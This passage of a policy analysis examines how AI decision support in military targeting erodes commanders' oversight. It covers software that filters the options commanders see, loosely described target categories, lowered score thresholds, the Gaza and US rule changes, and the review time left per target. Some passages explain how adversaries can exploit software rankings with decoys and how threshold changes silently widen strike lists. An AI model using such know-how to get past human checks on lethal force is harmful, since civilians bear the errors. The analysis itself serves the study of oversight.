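Wartime pressure strengthens the drafter in both models. It leaves the commander less time to investigate, which lowers E and makes the commander less likely to notice that the proposal is far from ideal. It also makes refusing more harmful, which gives the commander more reason to accept the proposal anyway. But pressure helps the drafter only when doing nothing would be harmful. If the commander already prefers to do nothing, the drafter gains nothing by proposing more, because any such plan would make matters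 worse.

The budget model may understate the drafter's power in one respect. In a school budget vote, the law fixes the fallback, so the official cannot change it. In a headquarters, the same staff or software that produces the plan often also estimates what will happen if forces do nothing. A forecast that exaggerates the danger of waiting widens the range of plans that the commander will accept.

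Like a planner who favors force, a ranking rule that gives points for destroyed enemy units can push proposals toward force, even if no one intends it. The score used to test COA-GPT gave such points.

### Options that never appear

The commander in the budget model lacks an alternative plan. Reading the existing plan more carefully would not help, because it contains no error and the commander already knows what it would do.

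Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for the military version of this problem, in which software selects the options a commander sees. Talbert contrasts this with cases in which people see the evidence but give it the wrong weight, such as the American Patriot missile crews who contributed to shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The crews trusted the system's automatic classification over human observations that contradicted it. Training in scepticism might have helped them, because they already had the contrary evidence.

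Talbert's example of a missing option comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for a particular person. The person left by a side exit with their head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. The system had not malfunctioned. After another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. Studying the feeds that the system did promote more closely would not have helped, because the analyst needed a hint from outside the system and access to the footage it had ranked low.

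Checking a plan for faults doesn't reveal whether the software discarded a better one. In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, the software presents a faulty plan in 10 cases and, in another 20, a sound plan after discarding a clearly better one. A hurried reviewer catches 5 of the 10 faulty plans, and a careful one catches all 10. Both approve the 20 inferior plans because those plans pass every check the reviewer can apply. More time would help with those 20 only if the reviewer spent it looking for other options.

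E in Aghion and Tirole's model should be read the same way. An informed superior in that model knows the value of every candidate project, including those the subordinate did not propose. Aghion and Tirole allow the subordinate to support a proposal with evidence that the superior can verify instantly and without effort. An otherwise uninformed superior who receives such evidence learns exactly what the proposed project is worth, but still approves it because it is better than doing nothing and the value of the alternatives remains unknown.

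Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require the software to present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. Talbert also proposes checks when an officer approves a strike, such as requiring the officer to state a reason for it, but argues that no such check can fully prevent the trap. An officer could give a good reason for attacking a target even if the software showed no alternatives.

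An enemy can exploit the same weakness. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces, and one side lost about half its strength. An enemy who learns what the software ranks highly can place decoys to match, and so supply some of the assumptions behind the commander's decision.

Talbert's logic is sound, but there is little evidence for it, and it is not known how common the triage trap is in actual headquarters. Talbert offers the hotel exercise as an illustration and gives no figures for how often software discards an option that a commander would have chosen. *MA-Bench* found that language models mostly failed by leaving things out, but it graded analyses of a problem, not sets of options.

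### Human filters, rival plans and open evidence

Human staffs filter too, as Simon described, and they may have motives to do so that software lacks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding background information, because a well-informed superior would overrule more of the subordinate's proposals. Officers may also filter to protect their careers or promote weapons they favour. The fair comparison is between software and a real staff, and software that showed the options it discarded could well do better.

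Human staffs have an advantage over a single model when their members make different mistakes. Suppose three planners work separately and each has a 30% chance of missing the best option. If their omissions are independent, all three miss it in under 3% of cases. If one model with the same 30% chance drafts three plans, they may share the same gap, and all three would then miss the best option in close to 30% of cases. A human staff also tends to remember what it rejected, since the officer who argued for the losing plan is usually still on the staff. But a staff that has worked together for years under one forceful chief may produce plans no more varied than a single model's.

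Commanders can also demand alternatives, which is the most direct answer to the budget model because the planner's power there depends on having no competitor. When inaction is as bad as a level of 0, the planner can get 80, but the commander would choose a rival plan at 50 because it is much closer to the commander's ideal of 40. Even a modest fallback helps. Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, because refusing a proposal then no longer means having no services at all. By the same logic, a simple plan prepared earlier and equivalent to a level of 30 would reduce what the planner can get from 80 to 50.

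A commander's demand for alternatives works if someone other than the original planner drafts them, or at least if the planner doesn't control which ones the commander sees. Otherwise, a planner who favors one option can satisfy a request for three by presenting that option, a close variant and something plainly unworkable. The commander also has to suspect that other alternatives exist and receive them in time to act.

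Aghion and Tirole note that when some of the possible plans would do real harm, a superior who knows nothing else can still withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not one of them. A commander could, for instance, refuse every strike that arrives without proof that someone has recently checked the building for civilians. This works only if the commander or a trusted officer can verify the evidence, and if the commander can accept the consequences of refusing. It can keep out the worst plans but does not recover a better one that the software discarded.

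Software can also show a commander far more evidence than a briefing officer could bring. In the invented report, the commander could click on 0.91 and find the 72%, the nine buildings and the remark about families. This would undo much of the uncertainty absorption if the system kept those details and someone opens them. Verification takes no time or effort in the model, but in an operations centre, if checking one target's sources takes four minutes, checking 30 targets takes two hours. The evidence must also cover what the software ranked low.

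Talbert accepts that there is not always time to give a commander alternatives. Against incoming missiles or a swarm of drones, machines may have to act faster than a person can compare options. The commander can then exercise judgement only beforehand, by deciding what the system may attack and under what conditions.

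## Approving categories of targets in advance

Category-level pre-approval is permission given in advance to attack anything that fits a description, within stated limits. The commander approves a class of targets and leaves each case to someone else. For example, an order might allow a battalion commander to attack rocket launchers in the northern sector with guided bombs until midnight on Thursday, if the staff expects no more than two civilian deaths. "Rocket launchers" is the description. The sector, weapon, deadline and limit on expected civilian deaths form the strike envelope, within which attacks need no further permission.

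A general who approves launchers as a category of target signs the order without having seen any of the launchers. Before each strike, someone else decides whether the object on the screen is a launcher and whether the strike stays within the order's limits. The more room those two decisions leave for judgment, the more the general has delegated.

### Who sets each limit

Most such permissions are in the rules of engagement, which at higher levels of command form a classified appendix to the operations order. According to the law and policy site Just Security, a group that includes military lawyers and operations planners writes the appendix, and the commander approves it.

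The rules also determine who may approve a strike. In American practice, this depends on the type of target and the expected harm to civilians, as the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) sets out. In Afghanistan, a strike on the same compound could also need a different approval depending on whether an American or allied aircraft was available, because American aircraft operated under American rules and allied aircraft under other rules.

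NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* uses the term "target engagement authority" for the power to approve an attack, and advises commanders to delegate it to the lowest practical level. The doctrine is most detailed on time-sensitive targets, which need an immediate response because they are valuable and fleeting or endanger friendly forces. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves broad sets of targets. Within those sets, the joint commander states exactly what counts as time-sensitive, who may approve an attack and how much collateral damage is acceptable. The air, land and sea headquarters then apply these instructions. A new kind of target outside the approved sets goes back to the council for approval.

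Commanders often use a kill box to set limits of place and time, marking out a block of ground and airspace where aircraft may attack without coordinating each strike with the commander who established it. Crews must still identify what they attack.

| Limit | Who usually sets it | Who applies it to a case |
|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds of target | Political leaders | The joint commander's targeting staff |
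| Types of time-sensitive target | The joint commander | Air, land and sea headquarters |
| Who may approve an attack | The joint commander, within the rules of engagement | The officer who holds the authority that day |
| Expected civilian deaths | The rules of engagement for the operation | An analyst estimates and the approving officer decides |
| Area and period | The commander responsible for the area | Controllers and aircrew |
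| Standard of identification | The joint commander | Analysts, often with software |

The people in the right-hand column also decide, in effect, which strikes their superiors are asked to approve. A strike needs higher approval only if the estimate exceeds the limit, so an estimate that is too low can keep the decision at the lower level.

A limit on civilian deaths also depends on the staff identifying the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction since replaced, notes that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. If analysts mistake a family home for a barracks, they will count the people inside as fighters and may expect no civilian deaths.

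### Descriptions that leave the choice open

Approving a category of targets in advance becomes hidden delegation when the category is described so loosely that whoever applies the description effectively chooses the targets. Two analysts looking at the same image will mostly agree on whether it shows a rocket launcher, but they may well disagree on whether a man in it belongs to an armed group, because membership is not visible.

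American signature strikes raised this problem without any AI. From about 2008, the CIA attacked unidentified people in Pakistan because their behaviour matched a pattern, or signature, that it associated with militants. One such pattern was armed men travelling together towards the Afghan border. Senior officials approved the practice, while the people watching the drone video judged whether a particular group fitted the pattern. Many men in the region carried guns, so the choice of whom to attack depended mostly on that judgement. The government kept the criteria secret, so outsiders could not check how strictly anyone applied them.

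In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had correctly identified the compound but did not know who was inside. The compound fitted the target description, which included nothing about hostages.

### Moving the threshold

Software can make a loose description look exact by turning it into a number. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 adults in a district are fighters, and a program scores every adult from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble known fighters. A standing order permits attacks on "identified fighters", which in practice means anyone who scores at least 0.90, because that is the program's setting. Somebody then lowers the setting to 0.70.

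| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 3,000 | 4,250 |
| Civilians on the list | 475 | 3,800 |
| People eligible for attack | 3,475 | 8,050 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 14% | 47% |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 750 |

Lowering the setting makes another 4,575 people eligible for attack, and 3,325 of them, or 73%, are civilians. The wording of the order stays the same, and the program's overall accuracy is unlikely to alarm anyone either. The share of the district it classifies correctly falls only from 97.5% to 95.5%, because most people are civilians with low scores.

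If the order allows up to five bystander deaths per strike, and forces attack everyone on the list separately, the total number of bystander deaths it permits also rises, from 17,375 to 40,250. Neither total includes civilians whom the program has misclassified as fighters.

A commander might defensibly lower the threshold, since the higher setting misses 2,000 fighters. But lowering it adds about 2.7 civilians to the list for every extra fighter. Whether that is acceptable is a value premise, so the person with formal authority should decide it. If a technician or an overworked intelligence section changes the setting, they have made the commander's decision, perhaps without realizing it.

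The list can also change while the threshold stays the same. An updated model may score the same people differently. If the program treats frequent changes of address as a sign of membership, an evacuation will raise the scores of thousands of families at once. The order and the threshold would not have changed, so the commander would have to track the list's size and error rate to notice.

### The Israeli order of October 2023

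The best-documented recent case of approving categories of targets in advance comes from Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It describes an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began. The order let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

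The category of eligible targets widened at the same time. Officers could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters while they were at home with their families. They could also attack lookouts, money changers suspected of handling Hamas funds, and tunnel entrances, many of which were inside houses. An officer needed a senior commander's permission only for strikes near a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. A few strikes endangered more than 100 civilians, and these went to senior generals or political leaders for approval.

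A second order, issued on the evening of 8 October, limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day. That would allow 25 strikes at the full limit of 20 civilians each, or 100 strikes that each endangered five. Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might instead read it as a quota to fill. The leadership removed the daily limit two days later but kept the limit on each strike.

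The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat and had also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

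The order delegated authority openly. Officers knew they had the authority, and their superiors meant them to use it. Units made less visible choices in applying the order. Three officers said their units accepted a man as a militant simply because he was listed in Lavender, a database of suspected militants, though the military denies that this was its policy. Officers also applied the limit of 20 to an estimate. When they lacked better information, they assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as residents of the neighbourhood overall, which they judged mainly by phone use in each of 620 sectors.

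This method could badly undercount people where the displaced had crowded together. On 16 November 2023, a bomb hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said the strike was aimed at a tunnel. If four-fifths of the neighbourhood's phones had gone, the formula would have given an estimate of about three people inside. According to two surviving brothers, there were 52, and at least 42 died. An officer relying on the estimate of three could have approved the strike and, on paper, stayed within any of the limits then in force.

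By then the leadership had begun to tighten the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. The earlier, looser limits probably contributed, but the count can't show how much was due to them and how much to the large number of bombs dropped.

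### American changes in 2025

In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields, CBS News reported in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth reposted the story with the word "Correct". The change gave commanders more freedom to choose whom to attack, with less White House review. A senior defence official told CBS that the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster but inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

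The earlier process was very far from category-level approval. For drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including the president, all had to agree. Two independent kinds of intelligence also had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved group, with no intelligence to the contrary.

ProPublica's *The U.S. Built A Blueprint To Avoid Civilian War Casualties* cites more than a dozen current and former officials, nearly all anonymous, who said the administration had also lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened target categories. The Pentagon and the White House did not respond to requests for comment.

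Monitors recorded 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, while reported deaths rose from 189 to as many as 359. Deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. A shift towards lesser targets could explain this, but so could other changes in the campaign. The reports attribute these changes to policy and do not mention software. The changes matter for AI because a score threshold has more effect when the category is broad and the officer who applies it is junior.

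### The case for deciding in advance

Armed forces have always given permissions of this kind, and the law does not require a general to approve each shot. Missile defence has no alternative. A ship's radar may first detect a missile skimming the waves at a distance of about 25 km. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds, and the crew has to identify and hit it in that time. The category is also unusually clear, since few civilian objects fly fast and low straight at a warship. Mistakes are still possible in missile defence, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

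Advance limits may also restrain commanders better than hurried review does. An officer who sets a limit weeks ahead can consult lawyers and isn't watching a wanted man on a screen while deciding. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when commanders receive a clear, low limit. The U.S. limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

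Commanders can also treat a limit on civilian deaths as permission to strike. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, because the four people around him might have been civilians. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell that night, says that Central Command then began setting limits in advance so that commanders could overcome such objections. Under a limit of six, for example, a strike could go ahead with four possible civilians present.

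Gersten later helped direct the air campaign against Islamic State and sometimes had to ask the head of Central Command for permission to exceed the limit. He says he received it "100 times out of 100". This suggests that the higher review added little once a request arrived, though having to wake a four-star general may have discouraged weaker requests. The Pentagon dropped the numbers from its doctrine in 2018, saying that they were neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, complained that the military did not compare its predictions with actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the estimates behind the limits were accurate.

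### Bounded delegation and open grants

Four features separate a permission that keeps the commander in control from one that gives control away.

An order approving a category of targets needs criteria that people can observe and check without the software, such as "a vehicle that fired a rocket within the past hour" rather than "a score above 0.70". If the order has to rely on a score, it can name the program version and the threshold, so that changing either requires the commander's signature. Outsiders also need to know the category. Lawfare pointed out in December 2025 that the Trump administration had published no list of the groups covered by its campaign of strikes on boats. Without that list, the public cannot judge whether a given boat fell within the category.

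If a permission has an expiry date, someone has to decide whether to renew it. Without one, a permission written in the first hours of a crisis stays in force until a busy headquarters changes it. In Gaza, the first reported tightening of the limit of 20 came after 29 days. NATO requires any restriction on attacking a valid target to state how long it lasts and who may lift it. But its doctrine doesn't include an expiry date among the eight factors it lists for guidance on attacking time-sensitive targets.

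Capping the number of targets limits the damage from a bad category or a lowered threshold. In the invented district, an order that allowed no more than 3,500 names would have kept the list from growing to 8,050 at any threshold unless the commander approved the increase. Schmitt's warning about quotas also applies to caps, so a cap works best if nobody rewards officers for reaching it.

The last feature is regular review of how people and software apply the category. If analysts thoroughly investigated 100 names drawn at random from the list, they would expect to find about 14 civilians at the higher threshold and 47 at the lower one, so a sample of that size would be enough to reveal the difference. Reviewers also have to compare expected deaths with actual ones. Eleven Israeli officers involved in target selection told The New York Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians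 its strikes had killed, which made it almost impossible to assess the model.

Such reviews need people with the time and authority to report bad news. When the Pentagon planned to cut its staff for preventing civilian harm, Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its own. Hegseth made the cuts despite a warning in a memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), that cutting them would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

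## Staff size, target volume and the time left for each approval

A commander who insists on individual approval for every target needs enough people and hours to look at each one. Review time is the time a person spends examining one proposal before approving or rejecting it. Four numbers set its average:

review time = reviewers × hours × share of time spent reviewing ÷ proposals

Suppose ten officers work 12-hour shifts, spend half their time on review and receive 1,000 proposals a day. Together they have 60 hours for review, or 216 seconds per proposal. If the headquarters loses five officers and new software doubles the number of proposals, each proposal gets 54 seconds. Either change alone would have left 108 seconds. If the rules also require two officers to check every proposal separately, each officer has 27 seconds for each one.

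Officers don't have to divide their time evenly. The original ten could spend one minute on each of 900 routine proposals and 27 minutes on each of the other 100, which may well be better than spending 216 seconds on every proposal. But they would need to know which 100 are difficult before examining them. If they sort proposals by the software's confidence scores, flawed proposals with high scores will get only one minute of review.

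### How backlogs shorten reviews

The formula assumes that work arrives evenly through the day. Real proposals come in bursts, and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers have enough time on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, one reviewer handles proposals that arrive at random, and the average time from arrival to decision is

time to decision = average review time ÷ (1 − load)

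The load is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up. With reviews that average four minutes, the delay grows like this:

| Load | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 6 hours 40 minutes |

At a load of 100% or more, the backlog grows for as long as proposals keep coming. Sharing one queue among several reviewers shortens waits, but delays still rise steeply as the load nears 100%. A headquarters that has coped well for months can therefore fall hours behind after a small rise in volume or the loss of one officer.

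Reviewers can shorten the queue a great deal by hurrying slightly. At a load of 99%, an officer who cuts the average review by 46 seconds, from 4 minutes to 3 minutes 14 seconds, lowers the load to 80% and the average delay from 400 minutes to about 16. The officer might save that time by no longer opening the original image or calling the analyst. The commander will notice that the queue is shorter but probably won't realize that the officer has stopped making one of the checks.

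Reviewers often have good reason to hurry, because a target such as a rocket launcher may drive away within the hour. A minimum review time would protect the checks only if the commander also accepted a longer queue, added reviewers or told the staff to send fewer proposals.

### What the published speeds measure

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that an American targeting officer could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the officer has 45 seconds per target instead of 120. The figure of 80 is one officer's best rate and covers only that officer's step. It does not measure how many of the 80 targets were wrong or how many of those errors the officer would have caught.

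Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target (GZERO Media, 2026). In Gaza, reviews reportedly took about 20 seconds each.

Other people may have worked on a target before the officer sees it. In deliberate targeting, the officer's 45 seconds could be a final check after days of work by others. If a drone found the target ten minutes ago, those 45 seconds could be most of the human attention the target ever gets.

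A short approval time per target is alarming only if the earlier checks are weak or out of date. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that this has happened at U.S. Central Command, and that Maven lets forces move from generating targets to selecting them faster than people can validate the steps in between.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the source of the best-known staffing figure. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell took part in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Officials have since repeated the comparison,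 including Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs part of Maven, who says in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) that the 20 could "match and even exceed" the earlier cell.

The 2,000 figure most likely covers the entire air operations centre where that cell worked, not the cell alone. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the war, describes the cell as a "25-person team". The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary from the weeks after the invasion, counts 1,966 people in the whole centre. None of the sources confirms this explanation. Besides pursuing urgent targets, the centre planned and directed an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days. If the fair comparison is between the two cells, the staff fell from 25 to 20.

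That comparison may be unfair to Maven because, according to Orban, the 25 worked with the centre's other planners before any attack went ahead. But the 20 also had uncounted help, since at least 21 companies contributed to the system and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The real saving in staff is somewhere between 20% and 99%, and the published figures do not allow a better estimate.

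The comparison also provides little evidence about accuracy. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so targeting errors could not kill civilians. The 2003 benchmark is also a poor one for accuracy. *Kill chain*, a 2026 essay on Maven's history, reports that Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders and that none killed the intended person. A small team could match that operation's speed and volume and still make the same kind of error.

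Army leaders have also set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco defines as "choosing and dismissing targets". *Kill chain* divides these among 20 people and gets 72 seconds per decision. This assumes that all 20 do nothing else and that only one person considers each target. If they spend half their time on other work, they have 36 seconds per decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the aim as helping "a commander" process 1,000 decisions. One commander working alone at the hourly rate would have 3.6 seconds for each. Some decisions are that easy, such as dismissing a parked lorry that the software has taken for a tank, but an average of 3.6 seconds leaves almost no time for the hard ones.

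The goal is far above the rate in the 2003 Iraq war. The U.S. Air Force counted 842 missions against time-sensitive and other dynamic targets in the first 720 hours of that war, or slightly more than one an hour. The staff must have also considered targets that it rejected, so it made more decisions than there were missions, but hardly several hundred times as many.

One of the largest improvements was in the speed of passing on target data, a step that involves little judgement, so it need not shorten anyone's review. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, it took 743 minutes to send the data on one target, an inflatable tank, to the Marines who would fire at it. Brigadier General John Cogbill told Army Times that the corps later cut this to under a minute.

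It does, however, let more targets reach the reviewer. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media, Maven's capacity was around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a headquarters used that full capacity, the same ten officers would have about 43 seconds for each target, and keeping the 216 seconds from the first example would take 50 officers. Commanders may consider fewer targets than the capacity allows, and part of the increase comes from finding and locating targets faster.

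### Headquarters cuts and the reasons for them

The Pentagon has been cutting staff while adding this software, but the official documents do not support the claim that AI was the reason for the largest cuts.

In a memo dated 30 April 2025, *Army Transformation and Acquisition Reform* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth ordered the Army to merge or close "redundant" headquarters and to reduce the number of generals "to streamline command structures". The next day, the Army's civilian and military heads announced the Army Transformation Initiative. In their *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025), they said they would eliminate 1,000 staff positions at Army headquarters, with the focus on filling combat units. The Associated Press (2025), in *Hegseth orders Army to cut costs by merging some commands*, also described a plan to save money and shift people to the field.

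Both documents mention AI separately from the staff cuts, in passages about new capabilities. Hegseth's memo calls for "AI-driven command and control" in theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027, and Driscoll and George expect AI in command posts to speed up decisions. Neither document gives AI as the reason fewer staff will be enough. Some headquarters may still lose staff and gain software for unrelated reasons, which would affect review time in the same way as a planned substitution.

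| Change | Status | Was AI the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts at Army headquarters | Ordered in 2025 | No. The aim was to fill combat units |
| Mergers of Army commands | Ordered in 2025 | No. The aim was to remove redundant headquarters |
| About 78,000 Pentagon civilian posts | Eliminated in 2025 | No. The Pentagon cited efficiency and readiness |
| Smaller staffs working with AI agents | Proposed in 2025 | Yes |
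| Fewer people in air tasking and ammunition resupply | Proposed in 2026 | Yes |

The Army cuts mostly affect people who do not approve strikes. Army headquarters in the Pentagon raises, trains and equips forces, while joint commands such as Central Command direct them in war. The mergers come closer to operational planning because they combine the Army's separate headquarters for North and South America, and merge the command that trains soldiers with the one that designs future forces. The Congressional Research Service lists the effectiveness of the changed headquarters among the issues Congress may want to examine.

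The civilian cuts are larger and harder to interpret. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the 78,000 posts were about 10% of the workforce, and that a watchdog found the Pentagon had not assessed the effects. The total does not show how many of these people prepared intelligence, maintained target files or trained planners. If many did, the cuts will weaken the work done before the approval stage, while the number of approving officers stays the same.

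Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff, and at least one other office that might notice such a problem is also short of people. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

There are good arguments for smaller headquarters. A large command post needs many vehicles, radios and generators, which an enemy can detect and attack. Members of a large staff also create work for one another. A smaller staff puts fewer layers between the evidence and the commander, which reduces uncertainty absorption.

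Some researchers explicitly cite AI as a reason for smaller staffs. Writing for CSIS in 2025, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer argued that AI agents could take over much of the routine work of the large staff sections that armies have used since Napoleon's time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), another CSET study, makes the most detailed recent case and examines two processes.

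The air tasking cycle takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's schedule of flights. Planners have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters have often held different versions. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy, aircraft may bomb the building. A single shared database would remove that danger and the work of reconciling copies. Scheduling software like that used by delivery companies could assign aircraft to targets in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this allocation step to take a few hours with human review, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. They would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed tactics to experienced people.

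The other process is ammunition resupply, which has become more urgent because Maven helps artillery units find targets faster and so use up their shells sooner. Faster targeting has moved the bottleneck to resupply, much as faster drafting moves it to review. Staff now gather supply figures by voice, email and chat, but software could keep a draft order and delivery plan constantly up to date.

These savings are estimates for systems that do not yet exist, so nobody has measured them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that a successful system may lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that the remaining judgements need, since AI does not speed up every step equally. A headquarters that has already given up those people would be in trouble if the software failed.

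### What a smaller staff loses besides hours

The review-time formula treats ten officers working for one hour as equal to one officer working for ten hours. This is roughly true for reading files, but not for noticing that an estimate is shaky, which often takes two people who disagree.

Suppose three analysts separately estimate how many civilians are in a building and come up with 2, 3 and 15. The commander learns that one analyst has a reason to think the building is crowded, and can ask about it. If the headquarters has only the second analyst, the commander sees only the estimate of 3. Giving that analyst more time may not help, because they may never have seen whatever led the third to say 15.

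A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object. If each person who sees a plan has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw and speaking up, a staff of 20 will produce at least one objection 88% of the time, while a staff of 5 will do so only 41% of the time. Real staffs do worse, because colleagues share assumptions and people in a large group may leave it to someone else to object.

The air operations centre of 2003 offers a little evidence that dissent matters. John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel who studied how it handled time-sensitive targets, credited the British officers in senior positions there with usefully slowing the pace of operations. Shifts under British leadership had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage, and the officer in charge stopped the operation from moving too quickly on numerous occasions. A measure of speed alone would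 have counted this caution as delay. The British officers also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their temperament doesn't fully explain the results.

*Kill chain* argues more broadly that organisations that run on formal procedures depend on people who notice when a case does not fit the rules. These organisations cannot easily admit that they depend on such discretion, so job descriptions leave the work out, and a reformer may mistake it for inefficiency and remove it. The argument is plausible and would explain why a cut can look harmless on an organisation chart. It is also hard to test, because it could be used to defend any post.

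A large staff may also lack skill. The centre in Iraq grew from 672 people before the war to 1,966, and only about 43% of them had formal training in that kind of work. A smaller team that had trained together for years might well have caught more errors.

Such a team needs practice to stay skilled. Officers learn to judge plans partly by writing their own, having a superior critique them and seeing them fail in wargames. If software writes the first draft, junior planners get less of this practice, and in ten years the headquarters will have senior officers who have written few plans themselves, despite approving many.

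Some evidence that people can lose skills this way comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

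That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned to the two periods. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies once they had the AI, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may account for some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also more like an image analyst's work than a planner's. The study is therefore a good reason for headquarters that rely on AI to measure how well their staff perform without it, but only weak evidence of what they would find.

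### Where the saved time goes

Software that removes drudgery could give reviewers more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS quotes him and argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour. It supports this by describing the software's features and gives no error rates.

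Cukor's percentages are rough, but they show how much depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose a team of analysts has 100 hours for 100 targets. By Cukor's ratio, each target gets 58 minutes of data-gathering and just under two minutes of analysis. New software then cuts the data-gathering time by 90%.

| Use of the saved time | Targets | Analysis per target | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
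| Before the software | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 100 |
| More analysis | 100 | 54 minutes | 100 |
| More targets | 787 | 1.8 minutes | 100 |
| Fewer staff | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 13 |

A commander who chose more analysis of each target would greatly improve the work. Choosing more targets or fewer staff would leave the analysis of each target as thin as before. More targets would also leave the approving officer less time to review each one. With ten hours to review the analysts' work, the officer had six minutes for each of 100 targets and now has 46 seconds for each of 787.

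In their ammunition case, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staff could use the saved time either to react faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that Army leaders want to use much of that time to make more decisions. That may be right in a war against an enemy with thousands of launchers, where a missed target can lead to many deaths.

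At least one large organisation has put much more machine-assisted work through human review without a visible fall in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

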